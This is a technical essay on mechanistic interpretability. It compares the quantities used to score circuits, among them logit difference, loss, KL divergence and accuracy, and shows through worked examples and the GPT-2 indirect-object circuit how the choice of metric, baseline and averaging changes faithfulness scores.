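# Logit difference or full next-token loss: what a circuit is asked to explain

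## Circuits and the quantities used to score them

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out which internal computations make a neural network behave as it does. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits, where a circuit is a small part of a model that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. To support the claim, they switch off the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour is left, usually as a percentage. That percentage depends on which quantity they compute from the model's output, and several are in common use.

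### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind many of the best-known circuits) it produces a logit, a score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

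p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), with the sum running over every token s in the vocabulary.

Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no natural zero, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The difference between two logits has a fixed meaning because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

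These models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, and its layers then add their outputs to that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network) processes each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the total at the last position into logits. Since each head's output is one term in this total, we can think of the head as raising or lowering particular logits by some amount. This is approximate because the model rescales the total just before the unembedding.

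### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge links a component to any later one that receives its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph, which researchers may specify by its nodes or by its edges, sometimes only at certain token positions.

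Whether a test keeps nodes or edges affects a circuit's score. Keeping a node keeps all its outgoing connections, including ones that the circuit's discoverers never selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping whole nodes raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges.

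The running example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To test a circuit for the task, a researcher runs the model on the prompt, overwrites the activations (internal values) of everything outside the circuit, and compares the output with the intact model's. This overwriting is called ablation, and there are three usual choices of replacement value.

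Zero ablation replaces activations with zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's typical output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so an ablated head could still convey that a name comes next, but not which one.

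Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its value on one other prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Conmy and colleagues repeat the argument for this method, which is that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could really produce.

The right replacement depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. For this task, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation is suitable if they take that as given and only want the circuit to choose between names.

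Every replacement also has side effects, because the components inside the circuit then compute with partly altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, collected 100 cases in which a score favoured whichever of two equally large circuits reproduced fewer of the behaviours tested on new prompts. Restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits reversed the preference in 96 of them. The cases were a selected sample, so this figure is not a general rate of repair, but it shows that a score partly measures how well a circuit tolerates the ablation.

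Faithfulness is the usual name for how closely the ablated model reproduces the intact one. Measuring it requires a quantity on which to compare the two models. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define a task as a set of prompts and a score on the output, which serves as this target quantity.

### The target quantities

This example uses a vocabulary of only four tokens to keep the arithmetic short. The probabilities below are invented, though 0.50 for "Mary" is close to the 49% average that Wang and colleagues measured for the correct name in GPT-2 small.

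| Next token | Full model | Circuit, rest ablated | Everything ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| John | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

**Logit difference** is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer:

LD = z(Mary) − z(John) = ln(p(Mary) / p(John)).

The full model's logit difference is ln(0.50 / 0.02) = 3.22 and the circuit's is ln(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08. The measure depends only on the logits of the two names, so a component that raises both equally has no effect on it, however much it changes the answer mass, the total probability on the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage because it separates the choice between Mary and John from the question of whether a name comes next. They also warn that the difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because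 the wrong one's fell, and advise checking the two separately. Some researchers extend the measure to groups of tokens. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version for verb agreement that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of the plural ones.

**Probability difference** is the total probability of a chosen set A of right answers minus that of a chosen set B of wrong ones:

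PD = Σ p(t) over A − Σ p(t) over B.

With one name in each set, the probability difference is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 for the full model and 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 for the circuit. The measure suits tasks with many acceptable answers, such as completing a date with any later year. The researcher picks the sets, but tokens outside them still affect the score indirectly because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. For example, raising the logit of "the" while the other logits stay fixed lowers the probability of every answer.

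**Cross-entropy loss** is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text:

L = −ln p(actual next token).

Lower loss is better, and the unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the text continues with "Mary", the loss is 0.69 for the full model and 0.92 for the circuit. The loss is calculated from the probability of whichever token comes next in the text. If the sentence had instead read "to the shopkeeper", that token would have been "the", and the full model's loss would have been 1.20. Language models learn by minimising this loss over large amounts of text, and researchers can compute it on any passage without a list of right and wrong answers.

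**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole distributions. With p for the full model and q for the circuit,

D(p, q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), over every token in the vocabulary.

With the invented numbers, it is 0.028 nats for the circuit and 0.527 nats for the fully ablated model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The formula does not include the correct answer, so if the full model is wrong, a circuit has to be wrong in the same way to score well. Any difference from the full model's distribution counts against the circuit, including a shift of probability from "the" to "a" that has nothing to do with names. Heimersheim and Nanda identify this as a drawback of the measure.

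**Top-answer accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the highest-scoring token is the right one:

accuracy = average of 1[argmax p(t) = correct answer],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Both the full model and the circuit score 1 on the example, because "Mary" leads in both. The fully ablated model, with "the" in front, scores 0. The measure depends on all the tokens that compete for first place, but only on their order, and a researcher may restrict the competition to a list of candidates. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) does so, and it also replaces the correct answer with the full model's own choice, which turns accuracy into agreement and makes the model's mistakes part of what the circuit has to reproduce.

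Researchers have not settled on one of these quantities. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence by default to search for circuits in language models. Computing another quantity takes little extra compute, since all of them come from the same ablated runs.

### Turning a quantity into a percentage

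A logit difference of 2.08 is hard to judge without knowing what a model with nothing left in it would score. One common remedy is to measure from that baseline. For any performance measure m on which higher is better,

share of performance recovered = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(model) − m(ablated)),

where m(ablated) is the value with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use this form with logit difference. They chose it because it gives both ends of the scale a meaning: 0 for a circuit that does no better than the ablated model, 1 for one that matches the full model's logit difference. With minus the loss as m, the result is the loss recovered. Wang and colleagues subtract no baseline and simply divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives the same percentage when the ablated model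 favours neither name.

KL divergence is a distance between two outputs, so it needs a different formula:

share of distance removed = 1 − D(model, circuit) / D(model, ablated).

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses this score to evaluate its account of a single attention head. The score cannot exceed 100%, because a distance cannot be negative, and it reaches 100% only if the two distributions agree completely on every prompt. It falls below zero when the circuit's output is further from the model's than the ablated output is.

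The share of performance recovered has no upper limit. Full models contain negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct answer on the task, so a circuit that leaves them out can favour "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does. If it gave "Mary" 0.60 and "John" 0.01, its logit difference would be 4.09, or 127% of the full model's. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation for scores above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that mislead the reader partway through, reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.20 for another. The circuit that scores 3.48 overshoots the full model badly, so it is not a better explanation than a circuit that scores 1.

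A circuit scores below 0% when it does worse than the ablated baseline. In the example, that baseline gives the two names equal probability, so a circuit that gave "John" 0.15 and "Mary" 0.10 would score about −13%.

Whether an overshoot should count for or against a circuit depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that papers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it resembles the model, so they split the score in two. Both scores use f, the share of performance recovered, at a range of circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f, so an overshoot raises it. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so an overshoot of 27 points adds as much distance as a shortfall of 27. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later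 competition that kept both scores.

Applied to the invented probabilities, the two formulas give the following scores for one circuit on one prompt.

| Quantity | Tokens it depends on | Full model | Circuit | Everything ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Two: Mary and John | 3.22 | 2.08 | 0 | 65% |
| Probability difference | Chosen sets, here one name each | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 | 73% |
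| Cross-entropy loss | The actual next token, here Mary | 0.69 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 86% |
| KL divergence from full model | All | 0 | 0.028 | 0.527 | 95% |
| Top-answer accuracy | All, by order only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The numbers in the table are made up, and different ones would change the order of the rows, for reasons that follow from the algebra of softmax. But the circuit, the prompt and the ablation are the same in every row. Mueller and colleagues remark in a footnote that "the metric defines the task". This matters for the best-known percentage in this literature, the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a percentage of the average logit difference between two names. A reader can't tell what "this circuit explains 87% of the behaviour" means without knowing which of the quantities in the table "the behaviour" refers to.

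## Why the same circuit gets different scores on different quantities

The scores in the last table differ because each quantity depends on a different part of the model's output. The softmax formula relates the quantities exactly, so a researcher can predict which kinds of circuit will do well on one and badly on another.

### Logit difference and loss

Take a prompt with one right answer and one chosen wrong answer, such as "Mary" and "John" in the running example. Let d be the logit difference and m the answer mass, so that m = p(Mary) + p(John). Since d is the logarithm of p(Mary) / p(John), it fixes how the two names divide the answer mass between them:

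p(Mary) = m / (1 + exp(−d)).

Minus the logarithm of this is the loss when the text continues with "Mary":

L = ln(1 + exp(−d)) − ln m.

The first term is the loss from giving probability to the wrong name, and the second is the loss from giving probability to tokens other than the two names. Logit difference determines only the first term. A circuit can therefore match the full model's logit difference and still have a far higher loss, because the total probability it gives the two names can be arbitrarily small.

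A second link between the two quantities comes from Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how language models count letters. Suppose we compute the loss twice on the same output, once as if the text continued with "John" and once as if it continued with "Mary". The softmax denominator is the same both times, so it cancels when we subtract:

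L(John) − L(Mary) = d.

Logit difference is therefore itself a difference between two losses.

Even with the answer mass held fixed, the loss is not proportional to the logit difference d. Increasing d lowers the loss at a rate of 1 / (1 + exp(d)), which is 0.5 nats per unit at d = 0 and only 0.03 at d = 3.5. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. Once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability hardly rises any more, though its lead over the wrong answer can keep growing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the ablated model 0 and a circuit 1.75, and their outputs are otherwise identical. The circuit scores 50% on logit difference, 80% on loss and 86% on KL divergence. So one paper could report 50% and another 80% for equally good circuits.

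With several wrong answers, an average logit difference does not even determine the first term. Datta and colleagues study words in which a letter occurs one, two or three times, and subtract the mean logit of the two wrong counts from the logit of the right one. If both wrong logits are 2 below the right one, the first term is 0.24 nats. If one wrong logit equals the right one and the other is 4 below it, the average difference is still 2, but the first term is 0.70 nats and the model gives the right count and one wrong count the same probability.

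### The three parts of KL divergence

KL divergence splits into parts that line up with the two terms of the loss. Think of the prediction as two steps: first whether the next token is one of the two names, then which token it is within the group. For a name, the probability is the answer mass times that name's share of it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln(p(t) / q(t)) breaks into one piece for the answer mass and another for the share. The same works for all the other tokens, with 1 − m in place of m. Adding everything up gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

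D(p, q) = K(m, m′) + m · K(s, s′) + (1 − m) · D(p_rest, q_rest).

Here m is the full model's answer mass and s is Mary's share of it, and m′ and s′ are the same quantities for the circuit. K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no choices with probabilities a and b. The last part compares the two distributions over the remaining tokens, each rescaled to sum to 1.

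None of the three parts can be negative, so a circuit gets a perfect score only if all three are zero. Logit difference affects only the middle part, because s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The loss on "Mary" depends on the product m′ × s′, so a circuit can make up for a weaker preference for "Mary" over the other name by putting more total probability on the two names.

There is also a direct relation between KL divergence and cross-entropy. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio gives

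D(p, q) = −Σ p(t) ln q(t) − (−Σ p(t) ln p(t)).

The first sum is the circuit's average loss on next tokens drawn from the full model's distribution. The second, the entropy of that distribution, is the full model's average loss on the same tokens. KL divergence is therefore the extra loss the circuit would have on tokens sampled from the full model. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the relation for any two models of this type.

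Text written by people follows a next-token distribution r that differs from both the full model's distribution p and the circuit's distribution q. On such text the circuit's expected extra loss is Σ r(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), which would equal the KL divergence if r were the same as p. Otherwise it can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence. It is negative when the circuit predicts the text better than the full model does, and the loss recovered then exceeds 100%.

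The KL sum weights each token by its probability under the full model, so unlikely tokens count for little. If a token has a probability of one in a million and the circuit lowers its logit by 10, that adds only about 0.00001 nats. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if neither distribution gives any token a probability below τ, the squared distance between the two sets of logits (centred to average zero) is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. They study separately trained models, but the inequality also applies to a model and its circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees almost nothing about any single logit, including that of a wrong answer to which the full model gives very low probability.

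### One prompt and two circuits

The next example uses new invented probabilities, chosen so that the quantities give different scores. In every row, all tokens other than the two names keep their relative proportions, so the third part of the KL divergence is zero.

| | Mary | John | All other tokens | Logit difference | Answer mass | Loss on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
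| Everything ablated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Circuit A | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.796 | 3.50 | 0.204 | 1.62 |
| Circuit B | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 1.39 | 0.825 | 0.42 |

The percentages below follow from the two formulas in the previous section, with the fully ablated model as the baseline.

| | KL from answer mass | KL from split between names | Total KL | Score on logit difference | Loss recovered | KL score |
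|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything ablated | 0.539 | 0.381 | 0.920 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Circuit A | 0.527 | 0 | 0.527 | 100% | 36% | 43% |
| Circuit B | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.151 | 40% | 100% | 84% |

Circuit A gives Mary 33 times the probability of John, the same ratio as the full model. But its answer mass is 0.204, barely above the ablated model's 0.20. Subtracting 2.12 from both names' logits in the full model would produce the same output, so circuit A could lack only the components that make a name likely at all. Its loss score is (2.30 − 1.62) / (2.30 − 0.42), or 36%. Its KL score of 43% comes almost entirely from the split between the names, which accounted for 41% of the ablated model's divergence.

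Circuit B gives "Mary" the same probability as the full model, so its loss is identical, but it makes "John" about eight times as likely. Mary's share of the answer mass drops from 97% to 80%, but the answer mass is larger, so the probability of "Mary" is still 0.825 × 0.80 = 0.66. For a study of how the model avoids repeating John's name, circuit B is a poor explanation even though it recovers all of the loss.

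Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give as one reason for using the loss that it ignores how probability is divided among the wrong tokens. They count connections that only shift probability among those tokens as unimportant, and hope this leaves fewer to explain than the full distribution would. Some of the excluded connections may implement habits that help on other text but don't affect the loss on the prompts being studied.

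Circuit B scores 84% on KL divergence despite losing 60% of the logit difference, because KL divergence weights each token's error by the probability the full model gives that token. The full model gives "John" a probability of only 0.02, so a large error in John's logit adds little to the divergence as long as "Mary" keeps most of the probability on the two names. Circuit B's error of 2.11 in the logit difference accounts for 0.089 nats.

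A third circuit could give both names the same probabilities as the full model and differ only on other tokens. Suppose the full model splits the remaining 0.32 into 0.20 for "the" and 0.12 for "a", and the circuit swaps the two. The circuit scores 100% on logit difference and loss. Its KL divergence from the full model is 0.041 nats, which is a score of 96% against the same baseline.

Top-answer accuracy can give yet another score. Circuit A multiplies the probability of every other token by about 2.5. If one of them has a probability above 0.08 in the full model, it becomes more likely than "Mary" in the circuit's output, and Circuit A gets the top answer wrong despite a perfect logit difference.

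Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits, found by four automated methods on four tasks, by their KL divergence from the full model and by how often they gave its top answer on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score matched the full model's answer less often. They point out that a small change can flip the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely, while a larger change may not flip it when the gap is wider. The KL scores and agreement rates came from different prompts, so sampling noise probably explains some of the reversals.

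### Where the scale starts

Circuit A recovers 36% of the loss when the ablated model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.10. Suppose the ablation had done more damage and reduced that probability to 0.001. The baseline loss would be 6.91 instead of 2.30, and circuit A would recover (6.91 − 1.62) / (6.91 − 0.42), or about 81%, even though the outputs of the circuit and the full model hadn't changed.

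The KL scores also change if the damaged model gives each name a probability of 0.001. Circuit A's rises from 43% to 87%, and circuit B's from 84% to 96%. The logit-difference scores stay the same because the damaged model still gives both names equal probability.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when a network is usually right and confident, computing its prediction from an unrelated input raises its loss so much that "even a poor hypothesis will recover near 100%" of the loss. They suggest using as the baseline the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each class is.

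For a language model, it matters a lot what the guess is uniform over. The table shows circuit A under four possible baselines, with the same loss of 1.62 in every row.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered by circuit A |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess between the two names | 0.69 | −334% |
| Ablated model with 0.10 on "Mary" | 2.30 | 36% |
| Ablated model with 0.001 on "Mary" | 6.91 | 81% |
| Even guess over 50,000 tokens | 10.82 | 88% |

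Circuit A's score is negative in the first row because it predicts "Mary" less well than someone who knew only that the answer was one of the two names. Its score is highest in the last row because the comparison there is with guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary, which predicts text very poorly. Circuit B scores 100% in all four rows because its loss equals the full model's.

*Causal scrubbing*, which describes a testing method developed at Redwood Research, uses a harsh baseline in its appendix. This "randomized loss" is computed after shuffling which correct label goes with which model output, and it is higher than the loss of a sensible guess made with no information. The argument for this baseline is that the researcher wants to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including confident ones, and shuffling represents having no explanation of them.

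The drawback is clear with two equally common classes and a classifier that always gives the right one a probability of 0.9999. Its randomized loss is 4.61. A coin flip has a loss of 0.69, so it "recovers" 85% of the loss without using the input. According to the appendix, the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and serves as an aid for comparing the sizes of losses. That seems right to me for any single percentage of loss recovered, though a higher one still indicates a loss closer to the model's.

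Logit difference also has a baseline problem. Suppose the replacement activations come from a prompt with the two names exchanged, so that "John" is the right answer. The fully ablated model then gives "John" the higher logit, with a logit difference of, say, −3.50. With this baseline, circuit B scores (1.39 + 3.50) / (3.50 + 3.50), or 70%, compared with 40% before. A broken model that gives both names equal logits would score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the same effect in experiments that patch one component at a time, where damage that pushes the output towards uniform lowers the probability of the wrong answer and improves the logit difference.

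On a fixed set of prompts, changing the baseline shifts and rescales every circuit's score in the same way, so the same circuit still scores highest. But the baseline does affect comparisons between tasks. *MechRL* (2026) uses the KL score to reward an AI agent that learns to find circuits for twelve behaviours at once. Dividing by each behaviour's own ablated divergence puts the scores on a common scale, and it also means that an error of 0.1 nats lowers the reward less on a behaviour where ablation causes a larger divergence.

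### Averaging over prompts

Published scores are averages over many prompts, and averaging can hide errors completely. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and a circuit has 0 on the first and 6 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the circuit scores 100% even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

The table compares four ways of scoring this circuit. The ablated model has a logit difference of 0 on both prompts, and only the split between the two answers changes.

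| Score | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0% | 200% | 100% |
| Loss recovered | 0% | 107% | 54% |
| KL score | 0% | 81% | 40% |
| Absolute error in logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row compares the circuit's average gap from the model with the ablated model's average gap, using the absolute size of the gap on each prompt. The circuit and the ablated model are both off by 3 on both prompts, so on this measure the circuit explains nothing. Shi and colleagues define faithfulness this way, as an average over examples of the absolute or squared difference between the circuit's and model's scores, or of another per-example measure such as KL divergence.

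KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel when it is averaged. But a small error on every prompt can give the same average as large errors on a few. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest error when rare failures matter.

KL divergence is never negative in theory, but rounding errors can make its computed value negative. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines edge scores, each of which is the KL divergence that results from ablating one connection. At PyTorch's default precision, 19%, 46% and 59% of the edge scores in three GPT-2 settings were either negative or off by more than 10%. The errors were in scores below about a millionth of a nat. They affected which minor edges passed a threshold but hardly changed the ranking of the largest ones. Calculating KL divergence directly from the logits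 removed the errors.

When the full model's logit difference varies between prompts, the score also depends on whether we average or divide first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. A prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, because that difference is the denominator. Miller and colleagues found that this choice changes the score of the indirect-object circuit, and that the circuit's results vary widely between prompts.

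Changes on different prompts can also cancel out in average loss, but only up to a limit that doesn't apply to logit difference. Loss can't fall below zero, so a circuit's improvement on any prompt is at most the full model's loss there. If the full model's average loss is 0.05 nats, improvements on some prompts can offset at most 0.05 nats of average damage on others. The limit is much higher on ordinary text, where the next token is often hard to predict.

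*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of this. A small program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that this number does not matter, it is replaced at random. The replacement removes the error in a quarter of cases, doubles it to 4 in another quarter, and changes nothing in the rest. The average error is still 2, which counts as 100% recovered, even though half of the program's outputs have changed. The article advises checking the loss on individual samples, where the problem is obvious.

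The same issue arises when researchers rank single components by their effect on the output. *AtP* (2024), which presents a fast approximate method for doing this, defines a cancellation ratio for a component with effects I on a set of prompts:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|.

The measure of cancellation is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, as effects of −3 and +3 do. The paper finds frequent cancellation across prompts from the indirect-object task and therefore averages the sizes of the effects. It does not measure how many important components a signed average would have missed.

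Still, some researchers want some effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. The model's preference between the two answers depends partly on its information about the animals and partly on how common each word is. If the prompts include matching questions about which animal is smaller, the effect of word frequency cancels in the average. A circuit can then leave out the components that track word frequency without lowering its score, whereas a per-prompt measure would count their absence as an error.

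The *Causal scrubbing* appendix argues for expected loss for a related reason. If part of a model's behaviour is noise, matching the whole distribution of its outputs would require explaining the noise, and even a randomly initialised network would need an elaborate explanation. One commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposed instead comparing the outputs by KL divergence on each input. Another objected that this would penalise an explanation for omitting random interference that doesn't affect how well the model generalises. The first commenter answered that a component with no net effect on one set of data may be crucial to the predictions on another, or may ruin them.

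I find the second position more convincing when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs, because we can't tell from an average over old inputs whether a component was noise or a mechanism whose effects happened to cancel out. Cancellation is harmless if the aim is only to explain why the average loss is low. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe both versions. In their own tests of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, they took the absolute difference in loss at each token before averaging.

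## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the score of a circuit of 26 attention heads. Miller and colleagues call this the most studied circuit in any language model. Other researchers have since tested it with different ablations, prompts and target quantities, and comparing their results can help show how much of a score depends on the circuit and how much on the test.

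### The heads and the original score

Wang and colleagues describe the task with a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the running example John occurs twice, so the answer is "Mary". They sort the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
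| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of this work if the name movers are ablated |
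| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced one head's contribution to a later component with its value on a prompt containing three other names, and recorded the change in the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A head that raises both names' logits equally would have shown no effect. The search therefore selected heads that affect the logit difference, and they then scored the circuit on the same quantity.

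For the final score, they used mean ablation and prompts from 15 sentence templates. They kept each head only at the token positions where it has a role, which leaves 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They did not ablate any MLPs, which matters for interpreting the result because the model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, which gives the 87%.

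Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. They report that its faithfulness was comparable to that of the full circuit. Half of the full circuit's heads therefore make almost no difference to the faithfulness score, so the score is weak evidence that the list of heads is right.

The other result comes from a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, ablating the same heads in the circuit and the full model should lower their logit differences by similar amounts. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Such gaps can arise when backup heads compensate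 for ablated ones. For example, ablating all three name movers in the full model lowers its logit difference by only 5%.

### The case for logit difference

For this task, logit difference has an obvious attraction: it isolates the choice between the two names, which is what the three-step algorithm describes.

There is also a mechanical argument. The residual stream at the last position is a sum of component outputs h₁, h₂ and so on. If u(t) is the unembedding vector for token t and σ is the scale factor of the final normalisation, then

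LD = Σ (u(Mary) − u(John)) · hᵢ / σ, with the sum running over all components.

Each head adds its own term to the logit difference. The terms share only σ, which every component affects slightly. The loss can't be split this way because it contains the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary, so each head's contribution depends on the output of every other component.

Heimersheim and Nanda give this as a main reason for trusting logit difference most. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. Its effect on logit difference is always 1, but its effect on probability depends on the rest of the model. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They conclude that logits are closer to the units a transformer works in, with exceptions such as a head whose output depends on how large the logit difference already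 is.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, one for its position in the sentence and one for which name it is. Wang and colleagues altered the signals separately by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from modified prompts. The table shows four of their six combinations. The last column is calculated from the average logit difference, as if every prompt had that value.

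| Position signal | Name signal | Average logit difference | Mary's share of the two names' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 97% |
| Original | Random name | 2.45 | 92% |
| Inverted | Original | −0.99 | 27% |
| Inverted | Random name | −1.96 | 12% |

Randomising the name signal lowers the logit difference by 1.10 when the position signal is intact and by 0.97 when it is inverted. The same change lowers Mary's share by 5 points in the first case and 15 in the second. Across all six combinations, the sum of one position effect and one name effect predicted the logit difference with an average error of 7% of the original value. The algebra above did not guarantee that the effects would add, since the S-inhibition heads act mostly by changing where the name movers attend.

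These are good reasons to use logit difference to find out what individual heads do, but weaker reasons to use it alone to score a finished circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction. They say the wrong metric is most likely to mislead during exploration, when researchers patch one component at a time and want to give partial credit. They expect all the metrics to agree on whether a proposed circuit is the right one.

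### The same circuit scored on KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit as a list of edges, as a reference for their automated search method. Wang and colleagues had drawn connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues linked every head in one class to every head in the next and added the connections to and from the MLPs. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's total. Their appendix reports both its logit difference and its KL divergence.

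| | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What stays intact | 26 heads at chosen positions, and all MLPs | 1,041 edges between heads and MLPs, at all positions |
| Replacement value | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Value on one such prompt |
| Prompts | 15 templates | 50 prompts from one template |
| Full model's logit difference | 3.56 | 4.11 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.10 | 3.24 |
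| Share of logit difference | 87% | 79% |
| KL divergence from full model | – | 0.44 nats |

The two percentages are fairly close given how much the tests differ. Even the full model's logit difference changes by 0.55 between them, which can only come from the prompts.

The KL divergence of 0.44 nats is harder to interpret. It is the circuit's average extra loss on next tokens sampled from the full model's predictions. Since exp(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, the circuit gives these tokens 64% of the probability that the full model does, as a geometric mean.

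Very little of this can come from the drop in the average logit difference. On a prompt where the model's logit difference is exactly 4.11 and the circuit's is 3.24, Mary's share of the two names' probability falls from 98.4% to 96.2%. By the chain rule in the previous section, this adds at most 0.008 nats, even if the two names have all the probability. The remaining 0.43 nats must come from differences that the two averages do not show.

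The circuit might, for instance, make names less likely overall. Suppose the full model gives the two names a combined probability of 0.5, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues' averages imply for their prompts. A circuit that cut this to 0.12 and changed nothing else would have a divergence of about 0.43 nats. A researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between Mary and John could reasonably ignore that.

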